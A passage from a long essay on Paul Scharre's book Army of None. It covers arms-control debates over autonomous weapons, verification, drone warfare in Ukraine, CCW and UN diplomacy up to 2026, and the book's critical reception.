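When the book came out, 22 governments supported a ban on autonomous weapons, none of them a major military power. Scharre notes that they included Cuba, Pakistan and Zimbabwe but not Canada, Norway or Switzerland, and he concludes that most wanted to constrain stronger countries. He also thinks many of them misjudged their interests. As the technology spreads, weak states may gain most from it, because a weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own is easier to build than a radio link that survives jamming.

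The motives of a ban's supporters do not show whether the ban is a good idea. Scharre's more serious objection is that campaigners had given the leading military powers no strategic reason to join. Their case centred on civilian casualties, and he could find no case where states had successfully banned a new weapon in advance for that reason. A government that respects the laws of war can reply that it already protects civilians, and that governments that ignore those laws would ignore a new treaty too, so the ban would disarm only the countries that complied.

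Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, the campaigner on the launch panel, had answered part of this in an interview for the book. He did not expect every country to sign, but he expected a comprehensive prohibition to create a stigma that would affect even those that stayed out. Human Rights Watch has also argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing that a machine chose to commit, a problem that better software would not remove. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) argued for acting early, a year after more than 3,000 researchers had warned of an AI arms race.

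The two men also disagreed about definitions. Goose told Scharre that defining the weapon at the start was unwise because it immediately opens a discussion of exceptions. The mine and cluster munition campaigns had left definitions until the end. Scharre replies that everyone already knew roughly what a land mine was, whereas people use "autonomous weapon" for anything from a homing torpedo to a robot with human intelligence. He is right that this makes the mine campaign hard to copy. A Hoover Institution (2025) background essay notes that the Patriot and the Navy's close-in guns already meet the American definition of autonomy without any modern AI.

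Evidence supports Goose's claim about stigma. The United States never joined the mine treaty, but in 2014 it adopted the treaty's requirements everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. The stigma later weakened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved antipersonnel mines for it in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began leaving the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Most members have stayed, and a treaty that reduces the use of a weapon for decades is worth having even if it eventually fails some countries. But the states that left did so because they faced a dangerous neighbour that had not accepted the same limit, which is the reason Scharre gives.

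Crootof has also worked on ways to regulate the weapons without banning them. In *War Torts* (2016) she proposed that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, even when no individual is criminally to blame. This would address Human Rights Watch's concern about responsibility. But victims could make a claim only after they had been harmed, and a government fighting for survival might use the weapons anyway and pay the compensation.

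### Four possible agreements

Scharre considers four agreements. The first is a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The version he finds sensible would forbid armed robotic vehicles that select targets without supervision. It would allow defences that stay in one place or sit on a crewed ship, as well as single-use weapons such as the Harpy, which cannot make open-ended patrols. He still expects this ban to fail, because an armed drone that waits for human approval may need only a software change to attack without it. Other countries could not see the difference, and a government at war would be tempted to make the change.

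Scharre was more hopeful about a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Armies had no established weapons of this kind to protect, and the public was likely to find them repellent. The rule was also simple, and he took it from the Navy engineer John Canning: "let machines target machines; let people target people." He also considered these weapons more dangerous, because a crew can climb out of a tank that is being targeted, but "a person can't stop being human." Scharre thought armies would lose little from the ban. Missile defences need machine speed, but a half-second delay in firing at a person seldom matters. In the first days of a war, when jamming is worst, armies would mostly attack radars, ships and aircraft.

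The third possibility is a non-binding code for how robotic forces behave when they meet. Its main rules would bar a robot from firing first and limit any return fire. The code is meant to prevent a war and would probably collapse if one began.

The fourth is a general principle about human judgment. Scharre derives it from the idea that the laws of war bind people, so a person must decide whether each attack is lawful. To do so, the person needs specific information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, and the weapon must have limits on where, when and what it can attack. Because the principle would not list which weapons are legal, it could outlast any particular technology. But it invites disputes like those governments already have over the words "meaningful" and "appropriate", and the history Scharre recounts suggests that vague limits break down in war.

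### Checking a rule about software

In the book, Robert Work tells Scharre that verifying limits on autonomy would be "very, very difficult". The difference between a permitted drone and a forbidden one may be a few lines of code. Inspectors could examine the code, but its owner could replace it after they left.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest working around this by limiting things that outsiders can see. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how intelligent they are. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads. Governments could also regulate observable behaviour, such as how closely a robotic warship may approach another vessel. Another option is to control advanced computer chips.

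The war in Ukraine has made the first of these ideas very hard to win support for, because small armed drones are now among the most important weapons on both sides. Scharre said in the 2024 Carnegie Council podcast that chip controls could restrict the most powerful AI systems while leaving about 99 per cent of applications untouched. Such controls would not be a substitute for limits on drones, because a drone does not need a powerful system to recognise a truck. Rules on the behaviour of ships look more workable, because few countries have large navies and navies can watch each other's ships.

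### What the fighting has shown

Scharre wrote in 2018 that nobody was known to have used a fully autonomous weapon like the Harpy in a conflict. The record has become less clear since then. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself. According to Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, Israel became the first country to use a drone swarm in combat, in May 2021. The drones in a swarm coordinate with each other, but a person may still choose the targets.

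The war in Ukraine shows more clearly why armies want autonomy. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Scharre, who had recently visited, said in the podcast that this was driving companies there to add autonomy. In one widely reported method, the pilot chooses a target and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, after jamming has cut the link. By Scharre's definitions, such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. Brookings adds a second reason, which is that armies run short of pilots and tired ones burn out. Software that also found the target would ease both problems.

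Drone warfare in Ukraine weakens the book's argument for banning only weapons that target people. Pilots there routinely hunt individual soldiers, often through heavy jamming, so a drone that can finish such an attack without a pilot is much more useful than Scharre assumed. The moral case for the ban is unchanged, but judged by military value, the factor Scharre considers most important, the ban has become less likely to succeed.

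### Geneva and New York since 2018

The CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In 2019 its members adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. They failed to agree on negotiations at a review conference in 2021, and in 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument by 2026.

Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China abstained. A second resolution passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In a committee vote in November 2025, the United States joined Russia in opposing another draft resolution, which 156 states supported. The resolutions called for reports and consultations but set no limits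 on weapons.

China's position has been less clear. In April 2018 its delegates said they favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. They defined these weapons as ones that nobody can stop once started and that learn to exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would have placed almost no limits on China.

At the review conference of November 2026, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to let the final report contain the word "negotiate". After talks that ran past four in the morning on 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument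 by consensus over the next two years, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thoni, says in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the process should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones governments can permit under regulation. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, dismissed the mandate as "watered-down".

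Scharre's central forecast, that a ban on fully autonomous weapons was "almost certain not to pass in the CCW", has held up. The leading military powers have not taken up the cause. He was less prepared for how many other states would want binding rules, although most of the 100 that do want something narrower than the complete ban that 22 endorsed in 2018. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots now takes a similar position. This approach combines two options from Scharre's book, a ban on weapons that target people and a requirement for human judgment.

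His own priorities have also changed. In the 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, he said a rule of "no autonomy" was probably no longer practical. He still wanted governments to agree on responsible military use, but he was more concerned about the safety of the most capable AI systems. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, he asks what, if anything, the United States, Russia and China could agree on.

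If the CCW fails again, the states that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as states did for land mines. They could finish it quickly because Russia and the United States would not be able to block it. But Crootof considers it a weakness in a ban if the countries that make and use the weapon don't join, and those countries are the most likely to refuse.

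## How the book was received

Most reviewers recommended *Army of None*. They liked Scharre's clear explanations, his interviews with people who build and operate weapons, and his use of his own combat experience. Stephanie Carvin, who teaches international affairs at Carleton University in Canada, predicted that it would be the most important general-audience book on the subject for at least a decade. In a short notice for *Foreign Affairs*, Freedman (2018) valued its attention to human fallibility as well as to what machines can do. The objections were mostly about what Scharre had left out, and they varied with the reviewer's field.

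Carvin published her review in Lawfare two days after the launch, and Frank Hoffman's followed a week later in War on the Rocks, a site for national security specialists. Neither review describes the event or how Goose and Crootof responded to the book that evening.

### What reviewers thought Scharre was predicting

Reviewers disagreed about how likely Scharre thought autonomous weapons were. In *A sober treatise on the future of warfare warns of the perils*, published in Science, Lucas (2018) wrote that Scharre predicted armed robots would "inevitably" dominate war at sea, on land, in the air and in space. Carvin, by contrast, praised him for not treating technology as destiny and for reporting unease within the US military about fully autonomous weapons. Peter Burt, in *Book review* (2018) for Drone Wars UK, a British group critical of armed drones, thought Scharre was perhaps too optimistic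 in doubting that states would use such weapons without supervision.

Carvin's reading fits the book best. Scharre expected armies to automate a great deal, but he wrote that "what we do with that technology is up to us" and presented the removal of human judgment as something governments could still refuse.

The Economist's review, *When weapons can think for themselves*, blurs Scharre's central definition. It uses "fully autonomous" for future weapons that could plan, solve problems and extrapolate from experience, and says weapons with general AI are perhaps 20 years away. By Scharre's definition, the Harpy is already fully autonomous. Someone who knew the book only from this review could conclude that the problem was decades away.

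The military journalist Thomas Ricks summarised the argument more accurately. In *The 8 Military History Books Tom Just Recommended*, Ricks (2018) recalls his New York Times verdict that the more freely a weapon roams in time and space, the more likely something is to go catastrophically wrong. He called the book "one of the most interesting books on military affairs" he had read in some time. Ricks generally leaves out books he does not think worth reading, so including it in his survey was already a recommendation.

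Other reviewers found the book inconclusive. Kirkus Reviews, which gave it a starred review, saw "no firm conclusions", and Mark Wolverton wrote in Undark (2018) that Scharre offered possibilities but no firm solutions. Nathaniel Lewis, a US Air Force lieutenant who reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, liked this. He thought readers could form their own opinions because Scharre let the experts speak and held back his own view until the end.

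The criticism is fair on treaties. In the Carnegie Council talk, Scharre stopped short of calling for a ban even on machines that target people. He is more definite about how armies should operate, and favours centaur teams wherever time and communications allow.

### Opportunities, rivals and allies

Hoffman (2018), a research fellow at the National Defense University in Washington, made the main military objection in *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are*. He recommended the book highly but wished that Scharre had examined the opportunities as rigorously as the ethical concerns. He warned readers not to expect much on how forces would fight with the new systems or how armies should reorganise around them. He also thought Scharre's caution was risky, because a rival with no qualms might gain the lead in artificial intelligence if the United States held back.

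Scharre does describe the advantages of robots, which can be smaller and more manoeuvrable than crewed vehicles, stay out for months and take risks that would kill a crew. But commanders can't learn from a list of advantages how to combine robots with crewed units, so Hoffman's complaint about operational concepts is still valid. Burt noted that Scharre's specialist papers go into more detail than the book.

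Scharre had a partial answer to the concern about rivals. He writes that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seems to be the assumption that others might, and he warns that this assumption could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. That is a good reason not to start an arms race because of a rumour, but it is less help to a government whose rival has already built the weapons, the case that worried Hoffman and Robert Work. Scharre gave much more space to competition with China in his next book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which is about artificial intelligence and national power.

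Carvin found that the book hardly discussed alliances, although the United States usually prefers to fight alongside allies. She asked what would happen when they could no longer keep up with its autonomous weapons, a question that concerns any country that might fight beside American forces. Allied systems would also have to work together, even though each country might keep its software secret. The Patriot's shootdown of a British Tornado shows how serious this problem could be.

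She also disliked the constant references to films, which she thought could distort the subject as easily as explain it. Scharre himself wonders in the book whether people would fear autonomous weapons as much if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Carvin expected to be in the minority on this point, and she may well have been. Hoffman built his review around the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Wolverton opened and closed his with *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a computer takes over the world.

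### Could the weapons make war more likely?

Hoffman feared that the United States would lose an advantage by being cautious, while Burt was concerned that governments with such an advantage would use it more readily. Scharre suggests that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties, as he thinks precision weapons have done. Burt was disappointed that Scharre did not explore the opposing view, that governments expecting fewer casualties may find war more acceptable. The two effects could easily work against each other. If each war killed half as many people but governments fought three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by 50 per cent.

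In their long review *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will transform future war"), the Chinese researchers Zhu and Long (2019) describe a related argument that Scharre does answer. Some scholars think drone swarms would favour the attacker and make governments quicker to use force. Scharre replies that the defender may have swarms too. His reply holds for well-matched opponents, but not for a country without such weapons, which is the kind of country a government hoping for an easy war would be most tempted to attack.

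The book also covers how soldiers might kill more freely if a machine makes the decision and they feel less guilt. But that concerns conduct during a war, and Burt was asking whether governments would start more wars.

Michael Klare, a peace and security scholar affiliated with the Arms Control Association, raised no objection to the book in Arms Control Today, despite Scharre's doubts about a ban on autonomous weapons. He criticized policymakers, who he thought had paid far too little attention to escalation. Most of the book deals with conventional fighting, but Klare gave particular attention to two ways autonomy could contribute to nuclear war.

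Governments might give machines more authority over launching nuclear weapons in a crisis. Drones might also be able to track the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear powers hide so that they can retaliate after a first strike. An enemy might then hope to destroy these forces all at once. A government that feared this might launch early, and its opponent might fire even sooner to avoid being hit. Fear that the drones might work could be enough to cause this, even if they were unreliable.

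Klare overstated the book's legal case for human control. In his summary, the risk of misjudgment rules out using the weapons without supervision, whereas Scharre thinks legality depends on the setting.

### Machine ethics and the prospects for a ban

Sean Welsh, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, complained only that Scharre was "a little dismissive" of AI's ability to make moral decisions. Welsh disclosed that this was his own research topic. The Williams Foundation, an Australian defence think tank, first published his review.

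Scharre had considered the idea. According to Zhu and Long, he discusses an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from carrying out an unlawful or immoral attack, and systems that would give soldiers moral advice. Welsh's objection has grown stronger since 2018 as language models have become much better at reasoning about context. Scharre later conceded part of the point when discussing Petrov with 80,000 Hours. The dispute has therefore moved from whether a machine can make a sound moral judgment to whether an army can depend on it to do so in an untested situation.

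Welsh also corrected the book's account of the campaign for a ban. Scharre had stressed that the campaign's supporters were not major military powers, but the book went to print before 13 April 2018, when China announced its support for a kind of ban. China was the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to do so, and campaigners added it to their list of supporters. The correction matters little because China defined the weapons so narrowly. Welsh himself called the definition "somewhat 'non-standard'".

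He also said that non-governmental organisations, not great powers, had led the campaign for the land mine treaty. This suggests that a campaign can produce a treaty without a great power's backing. But Russia and the United States stayed out of the treaty, so the example is less encouraging for people who want to restrain the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons.

The Economist's reviewer doubted that anyone could verify limits on software, a problem that Scharre and Lamberth later tried to work around. The reviewer also asked what terrorists might do with the technology. The book has a chapter on home-made robots, and Burt credited Scharre with showing that armed groups could build autonomous weapons from consumer drones and free software. An agreement between governments would do little to stop them.

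### A review from China

The review by Zhu Qichao and Long Kun is more critical than most of the American ones, although they had translated the Chinese edition with a third colleague and so had a stake in the book's success. Zhu directed a strategy institute at China's National University of Defense Technology, where Long was a master's student.

They considered the discussion of ethics the best part of the book. One argument they describe comes from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that killing by algorithm violates human dignity because nobody has deliberated over the victim's death. Scharre replies that no law or tradition has ever promised soldiers a dignified death, and that being torn apart by a bomb is no better. His reply shows that autonomous weapons would not make death in war uniquely undignified, but it does not fully answer Asaro, who objects to the way the decision is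 made, however the victim dies.

Zhu and Long found little analysis of how autonomous weapons would change the balance of power. Scharre expects the weapons to strengthen the great powers at first and to favour weaker states later, as the technology spreads, but his point that jam-resistant radio links are hard to build explains only part of this. They also thought he described his four possible agreements too briefly, a complaint similar to Wolverton's.

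Their sharpest criticism was that some of Scharre's views showed American hegemonic thinking and a sense of superiority. They objected to his calling countries such as Syria and Iraq "rogue states", to his using the Japanese name for islands that China also claims, and to an afterword that accused Russia of spreading disinformation and described China as moving towards a dystopian surveillance state. Researchers at a Chinese military university could hardly have endorsed those passages, and what the islands are called has no bearing on whether autonomous weapons are dangerous.

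The remark about rogue states is more relevant, because Scharre uses it to argue that the most cruel governments would ignore an agreement. But in his own history of arms control, democracies also abandoned restraint when the stakes were high. Britain bombed German cities, and the United States adopted unrestricted submarine warfare. A treaty would have to withstand that pressure on democracies as well as bad faith from dictators.

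### Prizes, publicity and later use

Some of the praise that buyers saw was advertising, which left out the complaints. The bookseller Givens Books lists an endorsement from P. W. Singer, who wrote an earlier popular book on military robots, alongside favourable lines from the reviews in Science and Foreign Affairs. CNAS, Scharre's employer, reposted favourable coverage. Its page *The future of war will be fought by machines* (2018) carries an interview from The Verge that praised the book as an excellent overview.

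Bill Gates brought the book a much wider audience. Time reported that he had named it one of the five books he loved in 2018, and Norton, the publisher, put his recommendation at the top of its page for the 2019 paperback. Gates had no part in the book's publication, but he is not a specialist in weapons or the laws of war.

In April 2019 Scharre won the William E. Colby Award, which Norwich University in Vermont gives for writing on military history, intelligence or international affairs. The prize was worth $5,000, according to the Associated Press (2019), and the runners-up included a memoir by James Clapper, the former director of national intelligence. Only a first solo book can win (CNAS, *Paul Scharre Wins Colby Award for Book "Army of None"*, 2019), so Scharre was not competing with the most established authors in the field.

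The book also reached universities. Masaryk University in the Czech Republic included it in the files for a course in autumn 2020, and the University of Pittsburgh hosted an online talk by Scharre on its ideas. Researchers have taken up problems it raises. *Tools of war and virtue*, a paper on how military institutions can cause people to lose ethical skills, opens with Scharre's story of the girl and her goats. Sparrow and Henschke devised their "minotaur" as an alternative to Scharre's centaur.

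The book's influence on policy is harder to establish. The Pentagon directive Scharre helped draft predates the book by more than five years. The Red Cross's 2021 position resembles two of his proposed agreements, but others had been making similar proposals for years, so the Red Cross may not have taken the ideas from him.

The passages on what computers can recognise have aged fastest. In September 2024 a reader writing on the personal website Tomeri called the book "a little dated" because face recognition had progressed since 2018. Scharre had by then revised some of his views. His accounts of the Patriot, the *Vincennes* and the interwar treaties have aged better, since they depend on how people behaved under pressure rather than on what software could do in 2018.
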